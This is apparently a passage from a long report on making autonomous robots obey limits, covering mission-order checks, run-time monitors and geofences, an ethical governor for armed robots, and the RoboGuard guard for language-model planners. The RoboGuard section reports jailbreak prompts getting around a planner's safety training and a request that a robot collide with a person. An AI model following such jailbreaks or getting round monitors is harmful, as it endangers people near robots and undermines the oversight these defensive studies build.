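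N(5) = 3, N(4) = 9, N(3) = 27, N(2) = 27 + 3 + 9 = 39, N(1) = 39 + 27 + 9 = 75

At a minute per run, an operator could go through all 75 runs in an hour and a quarter, so the paper's claim that a mission can be tested exhaustively holds for a mission of this size.

Much larger missions have too many runs for the operator to check each one. A chain of 20 goals, each with three exits that all lead to the next goal, has 3²⁰ runs, or about 3.5 billion. The operator could still check the 60 branches one at a time. This would show that each branch leads where she intended, because the next goal depends only on the current one and the latest answer. It wouldn't show whether each sequence makes sense as a whole. For instance, the vehicle can reach the rendezvous with or without a sample on board, and if the meeting is for handing the sample over, arriving without one is pointless. She would notice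 this in a full run, but probably not while checking single branches.

The top level originally could not contain loops, because a mission that can return to an earlier goal might never end. But operators at sea often want a robot to wait and try again, and by 2022 Brutzman and colleagues allowed loops that have a timeout. If the vehicle may start the search of Area A up to three times when constraints interrupt it, the 75 runs become 207, which is still manageable. If only a timeout ends the loop, nobody knows in advance how many attempts will fit, so the operator can no longer list the runs.

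The behaviours inside a goal are much harder to test. The draft gives the example of a vehicle that searches an uncharted area divided into cells. It moves to a cell it hasn't visited, checks for its target and moves on. If it can't go any further, it backs up and marks the cell it has just left as an obstacle. This method contains loops, and the vehicle has to remember every marked cell. The search always ends in a finite area, but a tester can't try it on every possible seabed. A ten-by-ten grid of cells, each open or blocked, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, which is more than 10³⁰.

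The proposed solution is a timeout that turns a behaviour that runs for too long into a goal failure, for which the mission order already has a branch. A bad search algorithm then becomes one more reason why a search might fail. This works for a behaviour that gets stuck, but it may stay stuck for a long time before the timeout ends it. Searching the draft's sample area of 500 by 3,000 metres, in lanes 50 metres apart at 1.5 metres per second, takes about five and a half hours. The timeout has to be longer than that, and a vehicle going in circles would continue until it expired.

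Containment doesn't help if the behaviour gives the wrong answer. A search with a faulty sonar may report that Area A is empty, and the top level will move on, as it should when a search correctly reports failure. A behaviour can also cause harm before it ends. Rehearsal can't reveal either problem, because the person typing the answers always gives a correct one.

### Checking an order before launch

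The group writes orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language so that the vehicle's software can read them. The language marks up goals, areas and limits with labelled tags, much as a web page marks up headings and links. Davis developed it in a 2006 dissertation, and the group's tools can translate the orders into several programming languages. In the draft's sample, one goal is to search that 500-by-3,000-metre rectangle with a 0.8 probability of detecting the targets.

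A syntax check can find a missing tag or a word where a number should be, but not a goal that no branch leads to or a vehicle without the sensor it needs. The group therefore adds a second check, the *Mission Execution Ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and the relations between them. It is based on description logic, a family of logics designed to be simple enough that a program called a reasoner can always finish drawing its conclusions.

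Some of its rules concern the shape of the order. A mission must start with exactly one goal, for example, and no goal may have more than one successor for the same outcome. Two further rules match the mission to the vehicle. In simplified notation, for a mission M and a vehicle V, they are

M6: performable(M, V) → for every constraint C of M, canIdentify(V, C)

M7: performable(M, V) → for every goal G in M, hasCapability(V, G)

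A vehicle may perform a mission only if it can identify every constraint and accomplish every goal. Supporting rules connect these abilities to equipment. If a vehicle has a feature that can test a constraint, it can identify that constraint.

Suppose an operator assigns the search-and-sample mission to a small survey vehicle. It has good navigation, a depth gauge, a chart of the shipping lanes, self-diagnosis, a search sonar and a sampler, so it can accomplish all five goals and satisfies M7. But it can't detect ships 5,000 metres away, and none of its features can test limit 5 or limit 6. It therefore can't identify either limit, and M6 rules it out before launch.

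She could respond by choosing another vehicle or fitting a better sensor. She could also delete limits 5 and 6, and the mission would then satisfy M6 even though the vehicle would be no better at detecting ships. M6 ensures that a robot can observe the limits in its order, but no rule requires the order to include all the limits the robot needs.

M7 is strict in a different way, because a vehicle without a sampler fails it even though the order has a branch for when the vehicle can't take the sample. To send that vehicle to search both areas, the operator would have to write a second order without Goal 2.

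The software did not fully support the draft's claim that the chosen vehicle can execute every valid mission. The draft acknowledges that M6 and M7 were difficult to express in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard it used, and that this work was still going on. Enforcing the rule that no goal may follow itself also required separate software.

In 2022, Brutzman and colleagues described two deeper problems with OWL. It makes an open-world assumption, so it treats a statement that nobody has made as unknown rather than false. Suppose the operator enters that the survey vehicle can perform the mission, and nobody has entered that it can't detect ships. The reasoner finds no contradiction and, applying M6, may conclude that the vehicle can detect ships, which is the opposite of what a safety check should do.

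The other problem is that OWL lets one thing have several names. If the operator enters two starting goals by mistake, the reasoner may infer that they are the same goal and report no error. The authors were exploring a different standard, SHACL, to avoid both problems. An operator can also get around the open-world assumption by querying the data directly. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) already tests missions with such queries, and a query could list every constraint that has no matching ability on record.

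### Errors that consistency checks miss

Even with flawless software, the check would be only as reliable as the statements people enter. "This vehicle can identify limit 5" is entered as a yes or no. A sensor might detect ships at 5,000 metres in calm water but only at 2,000 metres in rough water, and the entry would be "yes" in both cases. A ship doing 10 knots takes about 13 minutes to close from 5,000 metres to the 1,000-metre limit, but only about three minutes from 2,000 metres.

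The vehicle also has to recognise a breach before it happens, which means predicting its own movement and the ship's. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its method assumes this ability and that the conditions for an impending breach lie outside the model. It also claims that the ontology can be used to confirm that no possible run of a mission breaks a constraint, but this is true only of runs in which the robot's perception works as specified.

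A small error in the draft shows another gap. The search goal in the sample code allows depths from 25 to 75 metres, but the sentence explaining the code gives the range as 25 to 50. The published article may not contain the mismatch, but anyone could make this sort of mistake in a real order.

Neither check would catch it. The syntax check passes because 75 is a valid number and larger than 25. The ontology check passes as long as the vehicle can search down to 75 metres. The code and the sentence are each consistent, but they describe different missions. If a commander approved the sentence and the vehicle ran the code, the vehicle could go 25 metres deeper than she had allowed, perhaps into water she had reserved for another vehicle.

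The paper partly addresses this problem by requiring the vehicle to execute the same description that the human approved, so that no translation can change its meaning. But the commander still has to read the code and notice that 75 should be 50, and none of the four specialists who wrote the draft noticed in time. A simple safeguard would be to have software generate the plain-language version from the code and ask the commander to confirm the numbers.

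Limits can also conflict with goals in ways that the rules can't detect. Goal 4 is to meet vehicle 2, but if vehicle 2 is waiting on the surface and limit 6 is in force, the robot has to stay 1,000 metres away from it. A person who imagined the scene would see the problem, but the reasoner processes limit 6 only as a label attached to a goal. The order passes because the robot is capable of each.

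The group's claims for the method are therefore too broad. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* states as a precept that validation can give commanders confidence that robots will do what they are told to do and won't do what they are told not to do. The project's goal is to show that orders are free of internal contradictions. The checks do find contradictions in the structure of an order and, once the software works as intended, will find mismatches between the order and the vehicle's listed equipment. These mistakes are common and serious, and finding them early is well worthwhile. But the checks don't examine what the limits mean or provide evidence about how the robot will behave at sea.

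### Should AI choose the goals?

The group argues that artificial intelligence should not be used at the top level of a mission, at least for now. An operator can be responsible for a robot's actions only if she can foresee them. She can foresee them if the mission is a finite graph that she has rehearsed, but not if the robot works out its next goal by reasoning from general principles or by statistical pattern recognition. The group accepts AI inside a behaviour, where the mission order covers all three possible outcomes.

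According to Brutzman and colleagues, their group's first vehicle, Phoenix, ran its missions in the 1990s using predicate logic, which can express general rules about objects and their relations. The software tried to prove that the mission was possible under its rules, and the vehicle's actions were a by-product of the proof. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such a mission correct in advance. For their next vehicle, Aries, they switched to a finite set of states, which let them check every outcome.

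One of the draft's arguments for this switch is weaker than it looks. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list will prove every truth of arithmetic. The draft cites him as having proved that arithmetic can't have any axiomatic basis, but arithmetic has well-known axioms. His actual result has little bearing on a mission with five goals and a dozen yes-or-no facts about the vehicle, since a computer can check all the combinations. The draft's other concern, that the rules may contradict each other, is sound. If they do, a system that acts on what it can prove may do almost anything, and people who write long lists of rules do contradict themselves.

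The paper's ontology depends on automated reasoning, but that reasoning is done before launch, when a person can look at the result and the robot is still on deck. The paper argues against letting a robot draw its own conclusions about what to do once nobody can reach it.

Some methods of reasoning are also easier to check than the one Phoenix used. In their 2022 paper, Brutzman and colleagues single out work by Fiona Berreby and colleagues in answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. They think this approach could be tractable, and note that it can weigh competing ethical priorities, which their own method leaves to the person who writes the mission order. They worry that commanders might find it hard to follow, which is reasonable but a much weaker objection than saying that nobody can prove such a system correct.

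A harder problem is that keeping AI out of the top level doesn't make the robot predictable. The flow chart has 75 possible runs, and the operator may know them all. But which one happens depends on answers from the Tactical Level, where the robot may use pattern recognition to decide whether a faint echo is a ship. If it misses the ship, no constraint exit occurs, and the robot continues with a goal it should have ended. This can lead to a collision that the operator didn't foresee, despite knowing every branch of the flow chart.

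The most persuasive alternative would let a planner use any method to pick the next goal or route, while a run-time monitor, simple enough to test thoroughly, stops it from breaking a limit. The operator couldn't predict the robot's path but would know the limits it had to stay within. With such a planner, the Bluefin-21 might have moved into shallower water on its first dive in the search for MH370 instead of surfacing, with the same depth limit in force.

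Whether it is enough to keep a robot's planner inside fixed bounds depends on the robot's job. The operator of a survey vehicle mostly needs to know where it won't go and when it will come back, and a planner with fixed bounds provides that. An armed robot, however, can stay inside every stated limit and still take an action that no commander would have approved. This makes it much harder to argue against restricting such a robot to a short list of actions that a person has seen in advance.

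## Proofs and tests of on-board enforcement

A run-time monitor can keep a planner within fixed bounds only if it acts while the vehicle still has time to stay within them. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, software on the student's jet rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

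*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 that automatically pulled out of a dive after its pilot lost consciousness and could not respond to radio calls. The paper uses the case to introduce run-time assurance, in which simple, well-tested software supervises a controller that nobody has proved safe. That controller can be a human pilot, as it was here, or the planner of a robot that has lost its link.

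### How a monitor takes over in time

In the basic design, the on-board software repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The planner proposes a command, such as "keep flying north at 15 metres per second".
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be one step later, and how fast it would be moving.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
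4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking or turning back.

If the vehicle starts in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe, and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, the vehicle stays safe. Whenever the planner's next command fails the check, the backup controller takes over from a state in which it can still keep the vehicle safe. This proof does not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can replace the planner without repeating the proof. A bad planner may still make the mission fail, because the backup controller will keep interrupting it.

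The third step is the difficult one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that obey the limits now from the smaller set of states in which the vehicle can go on obeying them. Only the smaller set is safe. For a vehicle that can brake at a rate a, it contains the states in which

distance to the boundary ≥ speed² / (2a)

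For vehicles with more complicated dynamics, designers can compute the safe set before launch and store it, which makes the on-board check quick. However, the computation becomes very hard for a complex vehicle, and the result often leaves out states that are safe. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the mission and check whether it stays within the limits. This works better when the environment changes, but the forecast becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

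Another advantage of simulation is that the backup controller needs no proof. It only has to suggest an escape route, which the monitor checks. If the controller fails to find a new route, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed the monitor's check.

The designer also has to decide when the planner gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may steer straight back to the boundary, and the vehicle may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out its actuators. The F-16's system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to return control to the planner, which is reasonable with a working link but ends the mission of a robot that has none.

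False alarms can lead people to switch off on-board enforcement or loosen its limits. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. A robot has no pilot on board, but an operator who keeps losing missions to false alarms can loosen the limits before the next launch.

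A vehicle with several monitors needs a rule for conflicts between them. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a geofence, one existing design avoids the ground first, so the aircraft may cross the fence. A single monitor that covers both limits can search for a manoeuvre that obeys both. But Hobbs and colleagues note that such integration costs much more and takes longer, and separate monitors are easier to verify one by one.

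### How much room a geofence needs

The braking rule gives the width of the buffer that a monitor needs inside a geofence. Suppose a drone flies straight at the fence at 15 metres per second, the system takes half a second to react, and the drone brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before it begins to slow, and 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres while it brakes. In general,

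buffer = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate) + position error

so this drone needs 45 metres plus its position error. If its position estimate may be 5 metres off, the monitor has to act 50 metres from the fence.

With a tailwind of 5 metres per second, the same drone approaches the fence at 20 metres per second and needs a buffer of 77 metres instead of 45. Neither buffer includes an allowance for position error.

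A fixed-width buffer can also make a zone unusable. In a corridor 100 metres wide, a 50-metre buffer along each side leaves no room to fly. A drone flying along the corridor isn't approaching either fence, so a monitor that uses the drone's actual velocity towards each fence would let it through and intervene only if it turned towards one.

All this assumes the autopilot will brake on the monitor's command. NASA's Safeguard, a separate unit for drones, doesn't rely on the autopilot. Young, Dill and colleagues explain in *SAFEGUARD* that an ordinary geofence runs on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so one fault can disable both. They call Safeguard a Simplex design, in which a very simple system constrains a complex one. The prototype weighs about one pound, according to Tech Briefs.

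Before the flight, the operator loads one keep-in zone and any number of keep-out zones. Safeguard then tracks three boundaries for each zone. The hard boundary is the limit itself. The terminate boundary is inside it, set back by the farthest distance the drone could travel after termination. If the drone crosses the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggers a separate mechanism, which may cut power to the motors or open a parachute. A warning boundary further inside gives the autopilot a chance to turn back first.

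Cutting a drone's power is crude but does not depend on the autopilot. It usually requires more room than braking, because the drone keeps moving forwards as it falls. If air resistance is negligible, a fall from 120 metres, about the usual US height limit for small drones, takes about five seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels about 74 metres horizontally in that time.

| Speed towards the fence | Buffer if the drone brakes | Buffer if the power is cut at 120 m |
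|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7 m | 27 m |
| 10 m/s | 22 m | 54 m |
| 15 m/s | 45 m | 82 m |
| 20 m/s | 77 m | 109 m |
| 30 m/s | 165 m | 163 m |

Both columns include the half-second reaction time but leave out wind and position error. Air resistance would shorten the distance the drone travels forward as it falls, while a tailwind would lengthen it. A parachute softens the impact but can need even more room. A drone descending at 5 metres per second from 120 metres is in the air for 24 seconds, so a wind of 5 metres per second would carry it 120 metres.

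Safeguard's buffers depend on the drone's motion and shrink as it slows down. A drone that promptly obeys the warning therefore gets further from the threshold for termination, even while it is still drifting towards the fence.

The NASA team behind Safeguard used a program for checking mathematical proofs to verify the algorithms that detect and predict a breach. This work exposed awkward polygon shapes that the software might otherwise have handled wrongly. As a further check, Safeguard uses two methods to decide whether the drone is inside a zone. One draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how often the line crosses the boundary, and the other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. The team tested the rest of the system in simulation and in flight on several types of aircraft, but relied heavily on simulation for terminations because each real one destroys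 or damages a drone.

The proofs cover the geometric calculations but not the accuracy of the data they use. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) lists up-to-date boundary databases and reliable location feeds as requirements for geofencing. If someone leaves a hospital's helipad out of the database, Safeguard will not treat it as a forbidden area, even if every calculation is correct. Young and colleagues borrow data-handling standards from commercial aviation to reduce such errors. They require, for example, that an auditor can trace each boundary point to its source.

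NASA has continued with this approach. Ancel (2024) describes tests on small drones in which safety software runs independently of the autopilot. The software estimates risk during the flight and, if necessary, starts a contingency manoeuvre, either by itself or through the pilot.

### Filtering a command instead of replacing it

Switching to a backup controller can be more drastic than the situation requires. For example, a drone approaching a fence slightly too fast may only need to slow down. A safety filter changes the planner's command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle safe.

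Many filters use a *control barrier function*, usually written h. It is positive while the vehicle is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the command, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The vehicle may approach the limit quickly when h is large, but the permitted rate of approach shrinks with h and is zero at the limit. If the vehicle obeys the inequality from the start, then h(t) ≥ h(0) × exp(−αt). This bound never falls to zero, so the vehicle never crosses the limit.

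If several commands satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's command. A computer can find it by solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

For a drone heading for a fence, the simplest choice is to let h be the distance to the fence. Then ḣ is minus the speed, and the rule becomes

speed ≤ α × distance

With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may fly at 15 metres per second until it is 30 metres from the fence. The rule then requires it to slow at 7.5 metres per second squared, but this drone can manage only 3, so it would cross the fence at nearly 7 metres per second. The mathematics is correct, but no command available to the drone satisfies the inequality.

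A smaller α fixes this. With α = 0.2, the drone has to start slowing 75 metres away and never needs to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. That is safe, but it is twice the 37.5 metres that hard braking requires, again ignoring reaction time. A better choice is to build the stopping distance into h:

h = distance − speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The drone can then keep its speed for longer, and it can always brake fully as a last resort. A suitable h is much harder to find for an aircraft that can't stop in the air and has to turn.

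Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid writing the function down. Their system, Guardrails, continually simulates a backup manoeuvre and uses the smallest safety margin along the way as h. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command. The share that goes to the backup is

λ = exp(−β × h)

for positive h, where β sets how early the blending starts. When β × h is 3, the backup supplies about 5% of the command. At the edge of the safe region, it supplies all of it. This needs no optimisation and works with complicated aircraft models.

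The team tested Guardrails in September 2024 on a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. A human pilot stood in for an unreliable planner and tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700, but the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. The researchers report success in all 14 tests and believe this was the first use of a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

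The test of acceleration limits revealed more about how far the proof extends. The pilot pulled hard on the stick while Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, four times the force of gravity. In the team's model of the aircraft, the actual acceleration can't exceed the command, but the real aircraft overshot by a fraction of a g. The overshoot did no harm, and the pilot had asked for far more acceleration than the aircraft reached. But it shows that the proof guarantees the limit only if the aircraft behaves like the model.

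Fourteen successes also cannot show that such a system is reliable enough for passenger flights. A system that failed one test in six would still have about an 8% chance of passing 14 in a row. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. No programme of test flights could demonstrate that directly, so the argument for reliability has to rest on the proof, with the flights used to check its assumptions.

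According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters based on barrier functions intervene smoothly, avoiding the rapid switching that Simplex can produce, but they add complexity and generally need more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also reports the higher computing load, but lists chattering (rapid switching) as a weakness of barrier filters too. It considers blended control hard to verify, although Singletary and colleagues prove that their version is safe for any aircraft that matches its model. The 2026 paper favours Simplex for vehicles with little computing power. That seems right for a small robot with one or two easily predicted limits, where having a monitor that somebody can check completely matters more than smooth intervention.

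### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees assume that the model of the vehicle is accurate enough. The equations behind the F-16 tests treat the aircraft as a point and ignore wind. A moderate wind makes little difference at the speed of a jet, but it can carry a small drone off at a third of its flying speed. The buffer formula also depends on an accurate braking rate. If a heavy package or a cold battery cuts that rate from 3 to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 64 metres instead of 45, and a monitor set for 45 acts too late.

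Designers can plan for the worst values they expect. The monitor then checks every path the robot might take within the stated range of uncertainty, rather than a single predicted path. The guarantee holds within that range, but the set of possible paths widens with each step. If the range is wide, the monitor will intervene so early that the robot may get little done.

The guarantees also require that the vehicle can reach a safe state. A ground robot can usually stop, but a drone that hovers or circles is safe only until its energy runs out. The wind farm drones that Nagarajan and colleagues describe can then ditch in the sea, but an aid drone over a flooded town may have no safe place to land. A monitor can at most keep a drone from going where it would have no safe state within reach, which for the aid drone may mean not flying the mission.

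The guarantees for position limits also require accurate position data. Many vehicles get this mainly from satellite navigation, which is often disrupted by the same things that break the communications link, such as tall buildings and radio interference. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If the same buildings cause both failures, the figure could be close to 1%. An operator who plans for the two failures separately may therefore have no plan for losing both at once.

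When a drone loses both its link and its navigation, Jung and Nag recommend that it deal with the navigation failure first, because the usual responses to a lost link, such as flying home, depend on navigation. The drone suspends its lost-link response and tries to recover its position. If it succeeds before a timeout expires, it resumes the response; otherwise it lands. For NASA's 2019 trials, they give a navigation timeout of 10 seconds. The timeouts for the link were longer, at 30 seconds for acknowledgements of the drone's own reports and 300 seconds for commands. Jung and Nag also advise the traffic service to prepare for a navigation failure whenever a link is lost, because the drone would be unable to report one.

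The short timeout makes sense. A drone without satellite signals can estimate its movement from its accelerometers, but errors build up quickly. If an accelerometer is wrong by 0.05 metres per second squared, the position error is

½ × 0.05 × time²

or 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The buffer in the earlier example would absorb the first error if the designer had allowed for it, but the second is twice the width of the whole buffer. A drone that only holds its altitude and lets the wind carry it does worse. In a wind of 5 metres per second, it drifts 50 metres in those 10 seconds.

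Safeguard can use a second source of position data, which in the prototype was a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. The transmitters work well at a wind farm or an airport, where someone can install them in advance, but they don't help over a disaster area. Underwater vehicles have no satellite signal while submerged, so their operators have to plan for position drift on every dive.

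If a monitor has no position data, ending the flight at once keeps the drone inside its zone but may drop it on someone there, while waiting may let it leave the zone. The right choice depends on what lies inside and outside the zone, which the operator knows before launch and the monitor can't determine afterwards. A mission order should therefore include a fallback behaviour that needs neither a link nor a position, and specify how long the vehicle may wait before starting it.

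### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a constraint filter for armed robots in the late 2000s. He named it the *ethical governor*, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. When the rest of the robot's software proposes using force, the governor checks the action before it can happen. It permits the action only if the robot's orders require it and it breaks no prohibition based on the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Arkin's group demonstrated a prototype in simulation.

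Arkin hoped that such robots could eventually observe the laws of war better than soldiers, who act under fear and anger. His design resembles Simplex, with refusal to use force as the backup action. The robot can nearly always reach a safe state, because it can refuse even without a communications link or a position fix.

Limits on where or when a robot may use force are much easier to enforce than limits on whom it may use force against, because their conditions are easier to check. A geofence monitor compares a measured position with a stored boundary, and engineers can state the likely error in metres. A governor has to apply prohibitions that depend on whether a person is a civilian or is trying to surrender. No sensor measures either of these directly, and nobody can attach a reliable error figure to the software's answer. If that answer is wrong, the governor will apply its rules correctly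 but to a false description of the situation. Operators who can't reach the robot therefore have good reason to rely on limits of place and time.

### Robots that plan with language models

Civilian robots with language-model planners raise the same difficulty. A large language model is a system trained on text that can turn a request in ordinary English into a list of actions, such as "go to the loading dock, then inspect the door". It can also produce a harmful plan, by mistake or because a user asks for one. A geofence won't stop the robot from blocking a fire exit inside the permitted area.

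*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard called RoboGuard. Before the mission, a designer gives it general rules in plain English. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. During the mission, RoboGuard works in two stages.

In the first stage, a separate language model applies the rules to the robot's current map, a labelled network of places and objects. From "do not harm anyone" and a map with a person in region 4, it might derive "never go to region 4". It writes this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. It never receives the user's messages, so a user can't directly prompt it to ignore the rules.

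In the second stage, ordinary software compares the proposed plan with these statements. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot carries it out; otherwise, the software substitutes a plan that does. The researchers prove that the resulting plan will always satisfy the statements, whatever the planner proposed. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover dangers the language model overlooks in the first stage, since the second stage enforces only the statements it is given.

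The main test of RoboGuard compared it with the same planner running unguarded. It used ten versions of each of seven harmful requests in three types of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per method. The unguarded planner refused nearly all the plainly worded requests, and only 1.3% succeeded. When the prompts were crafted to get around the language model's own safety training, it accepted 92.3%. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or about five in 210. When the attacker could also see the guard's internal state, 5.2% succeeded. The guarded robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

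On a real wheeled robot, crafted prompts succeeded every time without the guard and never with it. The test included only 35 harmful requests, so the true success rate with the guard could still be as high as about 8%. The researchers think the real-world trials were easier than the simulated ones, where they could make the scenes more difficult.

RoboGuard's failures came from the first stage, which in some trials had to recognise that a hammer is a possible weapon as well as a tool. This stage depended heavily on the language model's step-by-step reasoning. In one set of tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the full system, 12.8% when the model wrote its statements without reasoning first, and 25.7% when the researchers also made its output more random.

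These are large improvements over an unguarded planner, but the experiments didn't compare RoboGuard with any rival guard. RoboGuard is also less independent than Safeguard, because the guard and the planner both used OpenAI's GPT-4o and relied on the same map. If the robot's cameras miss a person, neither the guard nor the planner will account for that person. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map as a requirement and leave checking it to other safety measures.

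Temporal logic can rule out a visit to region 4, but it can't ensure that a fast robot stops before it gets there, so RoboGuard doesn't replace a monitor that calculates stopping distances. The two can work together in what Hobbs and colleagues call a nested design, with one check on the mission plan, another on the route and a third on the commands to the motors. RoboGuard should check the mission plan, with a geofence or barrier filter at a lower level.

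A more immediate problem for remote work is that GPT-4o runs in a data centre, so a robot that loses its network loses both the planner and the first stage of the guard. Losing the planner may be harmless, since a ground robot without new orders can stop, but losing the guard is more dangerous if the robot still has a plan to carry out. In one demonstration, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. Nobody was on the map at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a rule that kept it away. If the connection had failed in between, no language model would have been available to write that rule.

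One remedy is to run the planner on the robot itself. *Distilling On-Device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025), by Ravichandran and a different group of colleagues, does this through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can run on a robot's modest onboard computer. In the RoboGuard paper, Ravichandran and colleagues suggest using distillation for safety reasoning as well.

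An on-board planner without an on-board guard would make matters worse, because the robot could keep making new plans after losing contact with the guard. The guard's second stage is conventional software and could easily run on the robot, but the first stage is less certain. Its error rate tripled when the model stopped reasoning step by step, so a small model that reasons less well might also miss more dangers. The RoboGuard experiments didn't test a small model.

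For now, an operator can avoid needing a language model to decide what the robot does after the link fails by having the guard write its rules while the link is up, reviewing them, and storing them on the robot. During an outage, the robot would accept only plans that stay within the mapped area and obey the stored rules, and would stop if it met a person or anything else that the rules don't cover. It would still need to recognise the person.

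## Simulations and field trials

Trials are needed to test whether a robot can recognise a person in its way, because formal proof cannot establish this. Trials of loosely supervised robots can show that a robot does its job without a communications link, or that it stays within its limits without one, and people easily confuse the two. A vehicle that completes a survey alone may never have come near a limit, in which case its success is not evidence of how it would have behaved there.

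### Phoenix and Aries at sea

The naval group that devised the constraint exit had by then run underwater vehicles for well over a decade. Its first vehicle, Phoenix, was 6 feet long, weighed about 600 pounds and went to sea in the mid-1990s. The researchers developed its control software in a swimming pool and then in a test tank, where an operator watched the vehicle and was connected to it by a floating cable. Before the sea trials, they moved the computer that ran the mission logic onto the vehicle. Phoenix followed a script with no branches for a failed step. If its software could not carry out the script, the mission ended in an abort.

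Aries replaced Phoenix in the early 2000s. It was about 8 feet long, weighed 1,000 pounds and could stay out longer. It lacked the sideways thrusters that had let Phoenix manoeuvre in a tank, so the group tested its mission software in the AUV Workbench, a simulator with a physical model of the vehicle. The group ran Aries missions that could branch on success or failure, both in the simulator and in Monterey Bay. Brutzman and colleagues reported in 2020 that Aries completed all its planned tasks before the group retired it.

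According to the same report, neither vehicle had run-time ethical constraints in its mission software. The group saw the need for them only in the early 2010s, when it began to think about experiments with larger and more powerful robots. The sea trials are therefore evidence that a vehicle can carry out a mission order by itself and, in the case of Aries, take the right branch when a step fails. They did not test whether a vehicle would notice an approaching breach of a constraint and end its goal in time.

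In one simulated mission, the vehicle had to search an area and keep out of several others, and its software planned a route around them. This came closer to testing a constraint exit but didn't test one, because the areas to avoid were on the vehicle's map before it set off. A constraint exit has to deal with a limit that comes under threat while the vehicle is pursuing its goal, for example when a ship turns towards it.

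### Four naval missions on a screen

The 2020 report, funded by the arms company Raytheon, applies the constraint exit to four missions of increasing difficulty. Brutzman and McGhee had already drawn the flow charts in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (2019).

The easiest mission is a search for a sailor who has fallen overboard. A drone or robot boat launches, goes to the sailor's best known position and searches if it can't see anyone there. It then tracks the sailor, without getting in the rescuers' way, until the sailor is safe, and goes to be recovered. The chart has five goals and three final states. After a success the robot halts and prepares for pickup, after a failure it halts and switches on a recovery beacon, and after an exception (this chart's name for a constraint exit) it halts and awaits orders. The mission takes place close to the ship, and the crew can order the robot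 to stand off or take manual control. The mission tests all three final states, but it doesn't test a lost link, because the design assumes that the crew can intervene without delay.

In the second mission, the robot goes over the horizon to find and follow a lifeboat, and the link may be intermittent or absent. The chart now includes preset timeouts and branches labelled "Lost comms" and "Low Fuel". Brutzman and McGhee suggest that when fuel is low, the robot might land on the lifeboat, attach itself or drift nearby, and act as a beacon for as long as its power lasts, instead of flying home as usual. A robot that stays is probably worth more to the people in the lifeboat than one that returns safely.

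Two of the chart's default rules are less convincing. After an unplanned failure, the robot halts and awaits further orders, as in the first mission. That is sensible beside the ship, but over the horizon the orders may never arrive. Under the other rule, if the operator defines no next step for a failed goal, the robot does whatever it would have done after a success. If she forgets the failure branch for "Locate lifeboat", a robot that finds no lifeboat would go on to try to follow one. It would be safer to refuse to launch any order with a blank failure branch, and software could easily check for that.

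The third mission has the same default, but skipping a failed step there could be much more serious. An armed robot protects a merchant ship from pirates for a long period, possibly out of contact. Permission gates control the escalation. A human has to confirm the robot's identification of the boats and authorise lethal force before the robot may use it, and the chart includes warnings before any attack. An operator would have to write the failure branch of each of these gates by hand rather than rely on the default.

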